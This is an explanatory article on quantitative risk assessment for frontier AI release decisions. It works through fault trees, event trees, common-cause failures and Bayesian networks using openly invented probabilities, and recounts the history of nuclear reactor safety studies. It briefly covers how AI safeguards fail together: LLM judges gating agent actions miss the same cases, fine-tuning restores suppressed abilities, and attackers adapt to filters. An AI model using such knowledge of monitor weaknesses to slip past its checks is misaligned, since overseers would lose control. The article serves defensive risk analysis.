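# Quantitative risk assessment for frontier AI release decisions when failure data are missing

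## What a release decision asks and why the failure data are missing

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating numerically how likely a harmful outcome is and how bad it would be. Engineers developed it for nuclear reactors, spacecraft and chemical plants. They break an accident into steps and attach a failure rate to each, such as two failures per thousand attempts to start a pump. Each rate comes from records of the number of failures and the exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the failures occurred.

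A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The developer of a newly trained model has to decide who gets access, when, and with which safeguards, before the model has any record of use outside the company.

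### The range of release conditions

That decision usually involves more options than yes or no. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the field, notes that different levels of risk may call for different strategies, such as gradual release, gated access and hosted access. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send requests to it. Five release conditions cover most of the range of options.

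| Release condition | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Switch the model off or change it at will |
| Selected partners | A few outside organisations under contract | End the contract, add safeguards |
| Gated access | Applicants who pass a check of identity or purpose | Suspend accounts, tighten the check |
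| General access | Anyone who signs up, through the developer's servers | Block users, add filters, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters and has hardware to run them | Stop handing out new copies; the old ones stay in circulation |

A staged release gives access in steps, often from the top of this table downwards. Internal use is on the list because it already exposes the company, and possibly others, to whatever the model does. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first. Outsiders know far less about how companies begin internal use than about how they launch models publicly.

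Under the first four conditions, a developer can add safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model if it finds in a new assessment that the risk is too high. These steps do not undo harm that has already happened, but they stop the exposure from growing. With open weights, nobody can recall the model once thousands of people hold copies of its parameters, because these numbers, learned in training, are enough to run it. The developer also loses control over the safeguards, because holders of the parameters can retrain the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that determined people can use fine-tuning (a short further round of training) to restore harmful abilities that developers had suppressed.

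### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition that much of engineering has used since. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its likelihood p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of them:

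R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For a model release, one scenario might be that a person with no training in hacking uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The likelihood would be the chance of this happening within a year of general access, and the damage might include delayed treatment as well as financial losses. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They also add one entry to the list of scenarios to cover all those the analysts have not thought of. That entry is larger for a general-purpose model than for a pump, because nobody can list in advance all the ways people will use the model.

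Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. Risk includes the likelihood that the source will cause harm. In their example, a rowboat and the liner *Queen Elizabeth* cross the same ocean, but the crossing is much riskier in the rowboat.

The same distinction separates two kinds of limit that developers can set on a release. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. For example, a developer might test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and add protections if it can. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, or of the probability of harm, above which the developer will not release the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a risk threshold when it sets an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds,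 some of which stop a release, while others require stricter safeguards at each higher level of capability.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, insist that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. Harm also depends on who uses the model and on how well the targets defend themselves. The point is easy to check against the table above. A model kept for internal use and the same model with open weights would score identically on every capability test, yet the risks are far apart. What speaks for capability thresholds is that a developer can apply them before release with tests alone, whereas a risk threshold requires an estimate of how often harm would follow. A former reliability engineer at ExxonMobil, writing in December 2025 in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier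 AI Research*, contrasts the years of historical data and the detailed causal models in his old industry with the benchmarks that AI companies have. He knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remained after its safeguards. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superhuman AI, and the essay gives its author's own view.)

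Even a good risk estimate is not enough to decide whether to release a model. "Considered in isolation, no risk is acceptable!" Kaplan and Garrick write; people accept a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and only if no other option brings the same benefits more safely. A release decision therefore has to compare the risks and benefits of the available options. For example, gated access might give security researchers most of the benefit of general access at a fraction of the risk. The risk of general access would then be unacceptable for that purpose, however small it was.

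Kaplan and Garrick use this comparative view to answer critics who distrusted the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear accidents, because no list of scenarios is ever complete. They reply that every alternative to building reactors also has an incomplete list, so incompleteness cannot by itself favour one option. This reply holds only partly for AI releases, because unlisted scenarios do not add the same risk under all five conditions. General access allows many more users and purposes than a contract with a few partners, and a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release if an unforeseen scenario comes to light.

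### Frequency, probability and two kinds of uncertainty

The second of the three questions, how likely, has long been ambiguous. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. They define frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, and it is a fact about the world even if nobody has run the trials. Probability is a number that expresses a state of knowledge. To give that number a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who calls an event 63.2 percent probable is as confident of it as of drawing, blindfolded, a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

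*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) distinguishes three ways to express likelihood. An analyst can state a frequency for a situation that repeats, and a probability for a one-off venture such as a mission to Mars. The third way, which Kaplan finds most useful, applies when a frequency exists but nobody has measured it, so the analyst draws a probability curve over its possible values. Much of AI release belongs in this third category. An agent run is one session in which the model acts by itself through software tools. Some definite number of agent runs per million will end in unauthorised access to somebody's computer, but nobody knows that number before release.

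A developer with no failure record faces two kinds of uncertainty. Chance variation remains even when the frequency of failure is known, just as a fair coin can still land either way. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the frequency itself, and unlike chance variation, it can be reduced by evidence. With no failure record, epistemic uncertainty is the larger of the two.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that someone with too few data has to use probability, which they call the science of handling the lack of data, as statistics is the science of handling data. They add that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities, an ideal that real assessors fall short of. The project page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, which presents a method for adapting nuclear-style assessment to AI, lists among the method's limits that assessors may give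 inconsistent probabilities for scenarios without historical precedent. Anyone can state a probability for any scenario, but whether it can support a release decision depends on the evidence behind it. When there is little evidence, the probability depends mostly on the assessor's starting assumptions.

### What a failure record looks like

Emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants have good failure data. They stand idle until a plant loses its normal electricity supply, and then they must start. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) compiled their record for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1998 the generators of the main emergency power systems failed to start 18 times in 4,773 attempts, called demands, or 3.8 failures per thousand. In 1999 they failed 8 times in 4,637 demands, or 1.7 per thousand. If the underlying failure rate had stayed the same, the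 26 failures would still split at least this unevenly between the two years about one time in thirteen, so the drop does not prove that the generators had improved.

Pooling many plants and years reduces this scatter. The industry estimate that Ma uses for comparison has a mean of 2.22 failures per thousand demands and a 90 percent range from 1.53 to 3.02. These figures still depend on rules about what to count. As a general guideline, a generator that takes more than 20 seconds to start is counted as a failure, and attempts to start one during maintenance are not counted as demands.

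A further difficulty, which will recur with AI, is that more than 95 percent of the demands are tests, and a generator might behave differently in a real emergency. Ma therefore looked at 597 unplanned starts between 2003 and 2022 in which the plant's equipment had lost voltage, and found no failures. At the industry rate, 1.3 failures would be expected, and the probability of seeing none would be about one in four. The result is consistent with the industry rate, but the check is weak, because even if the failure rate in emergencies were twice the industry mean, there would be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no failures in 597 starts.

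### Three gaps in the record for AI

A developer about to release a frontier model has nothing like Ma's tables, and both the reasons and the remedies vary by harm.

The most serious scenarios have never occurred, so analysts have no events from which to compute a rate. Ziosi and colleagues cite loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, as a risk that is harder to measure because relevant historical data are missing. The absence of events is still evidence, and Kaplan and Garrick apply it to their category of unlisted scenarios, which by definition have not happened in all the years of experience so far. How much it shows depends on the amount of exposure. In Kaplan's example, a hundred mice all stay healthy after a small dose of some substance. This result practically excludes an illness rate of one in ten, but it cannot distinguish one in ten thousand from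 one in a million, because a hundred healthy mice are the expected outcome under both. As use accumulates without a catastrophe, the highest plausible rate falls, provided someone records the amount of use. Measuring the rate itself would require several catastrophes, and the assessment is meant to help prevent even the first.

Everyday misuse does produce events, but nobody outside the developer knows the exposure, meaning how much the model is used. People report frauds, break-ins and harmful advice involving AI to public collections such as the AI Incident Database. Reporting is voluntary, and developers disclose little about how much people use their models and for what, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. If such a collection held forty reports of one kind of misuse of a model in a year, the rate would be four reports per million agent runs if the model had performed ten million runs,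 but four per billion if it had performed ten billion. The count of events is also unreliable. Jackson and colleagues list selective reporting and the difficulty of telling how far the AI or a person was responsible for an incident. Public registers of software vulnerabilities typically do not note whether AI played a part.

Waiting does not help close this gap, because another year of uncounted use adds failure reports but not the number of uses needed to calculate a failure rate. A developer can help close it by counting every query that passes through its own servers. But once people run open weights on their own machines, no one holds the logs needed to count their queries.

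The remaining gap is the easiest to overlook because a record exists, but it comes from a different deployment. Suppose selected partners used last year's model for six months, behind one set of filters, without serious misuse. The developer now wants to offer a stronger model to the general public behind new filters. The model, users and safeguards have all changed, and any of these changes could alter the rate of serious misuse. Jackson and colleagues warn that gains in capability can suddenly shift the probabilities of the associated risks.

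Engineers face a milder form of this problem whenever they estimate a rate for one plant from the experience of others. Kaplan and Garrick treat it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If φ is the unknown failure frequency at the plant and E is what has happened there so far, then

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

The prior, p(φ), represents what the analyst believed before looking at this plant, including the record of plants judged similar. The term p(E | φ) is the probability of seeing the plant's own record if φ were the true frequency. As the plant's own record grows, it comes to outweigh the record of similar plants. Until then, the estimate depends on the judgment of similarity, which can be wrong even for mature machines. Ma found 38 failures of all kinds among four generators from one manufacturer, where industry rates predicted 12.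 A new AI model starts with no record of its own, and how closely it resembles its predecessor is uncertain.

This gap would close over time if a model stayed in service unchanged, with the same safeguards and a stable set of users, but each replacement reopens it. To estimate how much harm a model adds, analysts also need a baseline of the harm expected without the model. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become harder to obtain as attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to see, until only experiments with recruited participants can supply the comparison.

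So a developer cannot just wait for the missing failure data. Data on the worst outcomes would come too late, and the rest may describe a model that is no longer in use. The developer needs to know which of the five release conditions it can support without these data, and what evidence would have to replace them.

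## Fault trees and event trees applied to a model release

Nobody has a failure rate for accidents in which a stranger uses a new model to cause serious harm, but a developer can break such an accident into steps, some of which are easier to study than the whole. The developer can test its filters before release, for example, and ask security specialists how hard its servers are to break into. Fault trees and event trees are diagrams for combining such partial estimates. Bell Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962, according to the short history in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), and Boeing developed them further for aircraft. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large study to use both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

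### Gates, cut sets and branches

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Gates connect the causes to their effect. An AND gate means that the effect occurs only if all the causes occur. For example, a car with two separate brake circuits loses its brakes only if both circuits fail. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough. For example, a car stops moving if the fuel runs out or the engine breaks.

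If the causes are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely, the probabilities combine as follows:

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both occur. For rare events it hardly matters, and analysts often just add.

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The failures of both brake circuits form one, because the brakes still work if either circuit does. A cut set with a single member is a single point of failure. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) describes how analysts usually then compare the cut sets by size, likelihood and common causes.

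An event tree runs forwards. It begins with a starting event and splits at each later barrier or decision, according to what happens there. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the probability of that step given everything earlier on the same path, and the probability of a path is the product of its branches. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, quote a short version for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues:

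P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". The branches need not be in chronological order. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that analysts can choose the order that suits their information. Analysts can combine the two trees by using a fault tree to find the probability that a barrier in an event tree fails.

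### A fault tree for one year of general access

Suppose a developer is considering general access to a model that could give dangerous help with a serious crime. Three safeguards are meant to prevent this. Refusal training teaches the model to decline such requests. An output filter, which is a separate program, checks each answer before the user sees it. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of use and suspends the accounts involved. All three lose their effect if someone steals the weights (the model's parameters) and runs the model elsewhere.

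The top event is that, at some point in the year, no safeguard prevents a user from getting the dangerous help. Every probability in this example is invented.

| Failure during the year | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Refusal training fails | 0.3 |
| Output filter fails | 0.1 |
| Account monitoring fails | 0.1 |
| Someone steals the weights | 0.01 |

A safeguard "fails" here if it has a gap for this kind of request that stays open long enough for someone to use it. The definition matters because a probability per year is very different from a probability per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 0.003 chance of getting past all three safeguards, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts would succeed would be 95 percent.

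The tree has two minimal cut sets. One consists of the failures of all three safeguards, joined by an AND gate, and has a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.003. The other consists of theft alone and has a probability of 0.01. An OR gate joins the two cut sets, so the probability of the top event is 0.003 + 0.01 − 0.00003, or about 0.013. Theft accounts for roughly three quarters of this, although it is by far the least likely of the four failures.

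To see which input matters most, an analyst can halve each in turn and leave the others alone.

| Invented input halved | Probability of the top event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0130 | |
| Refusal training, from 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.0115 | 11 percent |
| Output filter, from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.0115 | 11 percent |
| Account monitoring, from 0.1 to 0.05 | 0.0115 | 11 percent |
| Theft of the weights, from 0.01 to 0.005 | 0.0080 | 38 percent |

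Refusal training fails three times as often as the filter, but halving either failure probability has the same effect, because the failure probabilities of the three safeguards affect the result only through their product. Even perfect refusal training would leave a probability of 0.01, so with these numbers the developer should spend its next month on securing the weights.

### A cause shared by two safeguards

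The figure of 0.003 holds only if the safeguards fail independently. The filter and the monitoring might rely on the same software to recognise dangerous topics, so that one error in it would disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it is to use a beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partner.

Let the beta factor be 0.2, again an invented number. Of each safeguard's 0.1, a part of 0.02 then comes from the shared cause and 0.08 from causes of its own. The probability that both fail is

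0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 ≈ 0.026

instead of 0.01. Multiplied by 0.3 for refusal training, the term for the three safeguards rises from 0.003 to about 0.008, and the top event from 0.013 to about 0.018. Neither the filter nor the monitoring has become any worse by itself, so separate tests of the two would not show the change.

The shared cause also changes which improvements help most. Halving the probability of the filter's own failures, from 0.08 to 0.04, lowers the probability of the top event only from 0.018 to 0.017. Halving the probability of the shared cause, from 0.02 to 0.01, lowers it to 0.015.

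### From failed safeguards to harm

The event tree starts with the failure of the safeguards, the event at the top of the fault tree. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the probability of 0.013 from the version without a shared cause. If the safeguards fail, the probability that somebody tries to commit the crime with the model's help is 0.5. If somebody tries, the probability that nobody outside the company, such as the police or the intended victim, stops the attempt is 0.4. If nobody stops it, the probability that it succeeds is 0.05. These three probabilities are invented too.

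| How the year ends after the safeguards fail | Calculation | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 0.013 × 0.5 | 0.0065 |
| Somebody tries, and others stop the attempt | 0.013 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.0039 |
| Nobody stops the attempt, but it fails | 0.013 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.013 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 | 0.00013 |

The estimate for serious harm is therefore 1.3 in 10,000 a year. With the shared cause it would be 1.8 in 10,000.

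Suppose the developer gives access only to selected partners, and the chance of an attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.05, an invented figure. With everything else unchanged, the estimate drops tenfold, to 1.3 in 100,000.

These figures are sensitive to errors in the three branch probabilities. If all three are too high by a factor of three, the true figure for general access is about 5 in a million. If all three are too low by the same factor, two of the corrected probabilities are capped at 1, and the true figure is about 2 in 1,000, some 400 times as high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but an assessor who is too optimistic about one branch may well be too optimistic about the others.

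The ratio between the estimates for the two release conditions is much more stable than either estimate. If the same errors affect both estimates, the one for selected partners stays about seven to ten times lower than the one for general access. That would help a developer who has to choose between the two conditions but has little confidence in either estimate.

But the comparison contains a mistake that has nothing to do with the size of the inputs. A thief who steals the weights does not need to be a partner. Restricting access makes an attempt less likely only where the three safeguards have failed. After a theft, the chance of an attempt might well remain at 0.5. The analyst should therefore calculate the two paths separately:

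Safeguards fail: 0.003 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.000003

Theft: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.0001

Together they give 1.03 in 10,000, only a fifth lower than for general access. Threefold errors in all the branches changed the comparison far less than this wrong assumption about which branch depends on which. In this invented case, a developer would gain little from releasing to a few partners first unless it had already secured the weights.

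### What the trees offer before any number is known

The theft of the weights stands alone under the OR gate, so a developer who draws the tree can see that no filter compensates for it, even before anyone assigns it a probability. Analysts can also look for shared causes by asking what the events in each multi-event cut set have in common, such as a supplier, a set of training data or an on-call team. In the event tree, they can ask whether each branch would have the same probability on every path that leads to it. They can find the mistake about selected partners this way without any arithmetic.

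Barrett and Baum, whose 2017 work Touzet and colleagues summarise, drew fault trees of the ways a superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe, without assigning probabilities. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues likewise see value in building a risk model before quantifying it, because this reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and the steps on which an attack depends most.

Very rough numbers are then enough to choose a test. In the example, the total would rise from 0.013 to 0.019 if refusal training failed three times as often as assumed, and to 0.033 if theft were three times as likely. If the filter and the monitoring always failed together, the total would reach 0.04. The most useful test therefore sends the same difficult cases through both and counts how many get past both. The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave the National Academies a similar reason for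 splitting a nuclear terrorism scenario into acquisition, processing, fabrication and use of the material. It said that resources can then go to the terms that are most uncertain or could affect the result most.

Such a test can also leave the developer less certain than before. A tree covers only the paths its builders have thought of, and the National Academies point out that an analysis may uncover a new way for the system to fail, which then has to be added as another branch.

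### Whether a neural network has parts to analyse

Critics doubt that the method fits AI at all. Engineers can draw a fault tree of a reactor because its designers gave each valve a purpose and know what happens when it sticks. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers have no blueprint for predicting a frontier model's behaviour, because training fits the model's internal numbers to data. They also draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's argument that safety is a property of a whole system, and they reject methods that simply add up the failure probabilities of the parts.

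The tree in the example treats the trained model as one component, so the analyst does not need to know how the network works inside. A reactor analyst can likewise enter a diesel generator as one item without modelling its pistons. People designed the filter, the monitoring team and the weight storage around the model, and can examine each of them separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) analyses deployed systems at this level. It traces their failures to data, models, tools, human organisation and other sources, and pairs the failures with signals that operators can watch for. For example, an unclear escalation procedure can determine whether anyone notices and contains a technical fault.

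This reply justifies keeping the diagram, but the number for refusal training is still weakly supported. Ma's generators had a single function, which had been tried thousands of times. The figure for refusal training has to cover every wording of every relevant request, and it may no longer apply after the next round of training.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) gives two views of what to do when so little is known. In a passage he contributed, Garrick calls probabilistic assessment a way of thinking and, as in his paper with Kaplan, treats scarce data as a reason to quantify. The committee valued this way of thinking but insisted that no amount of probabilistic analysis can replace detailed knowledge of how a system works and responds to threats. Both can be right about a model release, since Garrick's argument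 supports drawing the tree and the committee's warning applies to anyone who treats 0.013 as a measurement.

Leveson's argument is strongest where harm arises from how components interact. Touzet and colleagues list system-theoretic process analysis as a method for such cases. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, such as an automatic approval while the human override is delayed. Drawing a fault tree is a poor way to discover such a case, although the tree can include it once someone has found it.

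### Attackers who choose their path

Unlike a pump in a power station, an attacker searches for the weakest point, and whether he attacks at all may depend on what the defenders have done. The 0.5 in the event tree treats his decision as a chance event that the defenses don't affect.

For the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment, specialists had to predict how terrorists would behave. A 2008 review, quoted by the National Research Council, objected that the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be results of the analysis, not inputs to it, and that fixed probabilities are unsuitable for opponents who can observe a defence and react to it. The council's 2013 committee, which studied whether states might use civilian nuclear technology to build weapons, found no successful application of probabilistic assessment to security, though it acknowledged that secrecy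 might explain why.

Some methods derive the attacker's choice as part of the analysis. In game theory, the analyst works out what each side would do in response to the other, given what both know, want and have. In adversarial risk analysis, which the National Academies describe as relatively new, the analyst expresses the defender's uncertainty as probability distributions over the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs, and derives from them a distribution over the opponent's actions. According to the National Academies, the method suits a small number of opponents about whom analysts know a good deal, such as a hostile state, and would be hard to apply to opportunistic terrorists. General access to an AI model resembles the case of opportunistic terrorists, because anyone who signs up could be the attacker. The 2013 committee thought approaches based on game theory were promising but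 found no record of success in real situations.

The simple trees already deal with part of the problem. An OR gate counts the top event if any route is open, so the 0.013 already covers an attacker who tries every route. Setting the probability that he attacks to 1 removes the guess about his decision, and the result is then the probability of harm if somebody tries. For general access, the invented figures give 0.013 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 2.6 in 10,000, only twice the earlier estimate. The result for selected partners is also 2.6 in 10,000, because the two conditions differed only in the probability now set to 1. A developer who wants credit for limiting access to fewer users therefore needs evidence about who they are, such as contracts or identity checks.

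The probabilities for the safeguards have the same weakness. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing, or deceptive messages meant to obtain passwords or money. Attackers whose first hundred attempts fail learn from those failures, so treating the attempts as independent underestimates the chance that one eventually gets through. The 0.1 for the filter should therefore describe its performance against people who keep trying, which a test with a fixed list of requests does not measure.

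### How strongly real safeguards fail together

Several weak layers of protection can look strong together when their failure probabilities are multiplied as if they were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm and seven conditions under which such techniques can fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would give no extra protection.

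Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far the multiplication holds for gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as a command to delete a database, before they take effect. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran the gates on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

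| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4 and 10.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Two judges | 10.5 percent each | 1.1 percent | 5.2 percent |

About half of the actions that got past one judge also got past the other. That gives a beta factor of about 0.46, more than twice the 0.2 invented for the example. The fixed rules and the judge failed almost independently, presumably because they work so differently.

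These figures come from gates on agents' actions and do not transfer directly to safeguards against misuse. Yang also did not test an attacker who adapted to the gates, and warns against relying on the near-independence of rules and judges when an attacker targets cases that both miss. It is also unclear why the judges tend to miss the same actions. Some actions are harder to recognise than others, which explained between 32 and 62 percent of the link between the judges' errors, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

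Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule gate's own misses by a fifth. But the new rules caught none of the actions that had slipped past any combination of three judges and the original rules. This matters to developers choosing safeguards, because a safeguard can score better on its own without improving the combined defence.

### Bayesian networks and what they cost

Analysts can account for shared failures by including them in the model. The beta factor does this for one pair of similar components, and a Bayesian network does it for any number of variables. Each variable in the network is a node with a set of possible states, and arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

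In the worked example, a node for the shared software error would have arrows to the filter and to the monitoring. The error occurs with a probability of 0.02 and disables both. Without it, each fails with a probability of 0.08. The network gives the same probability of joint failure as the beta factor, 0.026, and also shows how evidence about one safeguard changes the estimate for the other. If the developer discovers that the monitoring has failed, the probability that the filter has also failed rises from 0.10 to 0.27, because the shared error has become a likely explanation. If the two safeguards were independent, it would stay at 0.10. With real inputs, a developer could use the updated probability to decide whether to restrict access while it checks the filter.

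In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using such networks to decide when a model's contribution to cyber attacks becomes intolerable. They object that the companies' capability thresholds for cyber attacks are yes-or-no limits, often stated in undefined terms such as "meaningful" or "significant". A network would give a probability for each level of risk, such as low, medium, high or intolerable. Its nodes would represent what the model can do, how attackers behave and how well defenders are prepared. One arrow might run from the model's autonomy to the scale of attack that someone can carry out.

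The probabilities would come from test results, threat reports and specialists' judgment. Analysts can combine a specialist's estimate with real data by treating the estimate as a certain number of observations. They could then vary one input at a time to find which advance in capability would bring the model closest to the threshold, or which defence would reduce the risk most. The paper uses phishing as a worked example and does not propose a definitive threshold.

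Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to fault trees, which they consider too static to monitor systems that change. They point to chemical plants, where analysts have used networks to model how a failure in one unit spreads to others. Their claim that networks give meaningful results even when data are scarce is harder to accept for AI, because the output then depends mostly on starting assumptions. They also concede that there may be too little data for a complex network, and that for intolerable risks there are no objective data to check a network against.

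Modelling dependence also requires more probabilities. Two independent safeguards need two, but if they share a cause, a general network needs five: one for the cause, and two for each safeguard, with and without the cause. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no influences needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that the possible links between pairs of parameters grow from 10 in a model with five parameters to 45 in one with ten. Most current AI risk models avoid the problem by assuming independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. But they also warn that the numbers needed to describe such links can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. Standard networks also cannot contain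 loops, so representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other requires a more elaborate model.

For these reasons, a small network is better for a release decision. The developer can begin with the fault tree, add a shared cause to the cut sets that contribute most to the total, and leave out any link that no test or specialist could inform. In the example, the developer would add one node for the error shared by the filter and the monitoring, and could estimate its probability by testing the two together.

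## How earlier risk estimates fared when the failure record was thin

Nobody can yet compare a fault tree for an AI release with what happened afterwards, but engineers used the same method on nuclear reactors before any American commercial plant of the usual type had had a serious accident. Several accidents since then show which parts of the early estimates were accurate.

### A core melt that had never happened

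In 1957 US government analysts estimated how much damage a large reactor accident could do, but not how likely one was. No commercial plant was running yet, and they lacked the techniques and engineering details to calculate a probability. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the project and published his report as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

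A core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, was the accident that mattered most, because large amounts of radioactivity can hardly escape in any other way. Reactors of the types Rasmussen studied had run for some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a core melt. His team therefore calculated how likely one was from failure data for pumps, pipes and valves, and from estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. They used event trees to trace thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail.

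The Reactor Safety Study estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000). The team knew that earlier uses of these techniques had tended to produce failure estimates too low to match common experience. They still told the public in the executive summary that, with 100 reactors operating, a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that did.

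### What the reviewers rejected

After fierce criticism, the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Choices such as making cautious regulatory assumptions and giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident had raised the figure, while others, above all the poor treatment of common-cause failures, had lowered it. The reviewers were certain only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

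Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in 10¹² attempts. If one rod's failure brings down all three in 1 percent of cases, the figure is once in 10⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes:

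√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high, and nothing in the data favoured one average over the other. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which relied on a single event, also thin evidence, but one that had been observed. A test at a German plant had found that a shutdown system did not work. One such failure in 659 reactor-years, with monthly tests, implies that the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate for the system.

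Elsewhere, the team sometimes based a probability distribution on a few data points, and it had to use records from ordinary industrial service to estimate how equipment would perform in the extreme conditions of an accident. It examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked an automatic pump shut-off that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in the reactor studied.

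Understated uncertainty does more harm than it seems to. The team reported medians, and for the skewed (log-normal) distributions they used, the mean lies above the median and rises with the spread. If the 90 percent range runs from the median divided by k to the median multiplied by k, then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln k / 1.645

With k = 5, a median of 1 in 20,000 implies a mean of about 1 in 12,000. With k = 30, a value chosen only for illustration, the same median implies a mean of about 1 in 2,400. An analyst can therefore be right about the median and still badly underestimate how many accidents to expect.

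While others thought the study was too optimistic, the *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, though its error bars were 13 times too small. The comparison came from Science Applications, a firm that had helped produce the study's data analysis and fault trees.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation, quotes the commission as also saying that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The commission kept the method but told its staff to use it cautiously. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short official history from the NRC, reports that one official recalled a "chilling effect".

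### What Three Mile Island confirmed

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks of coolant and human error among the important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC gave these too little attention in both its research and its regulation.

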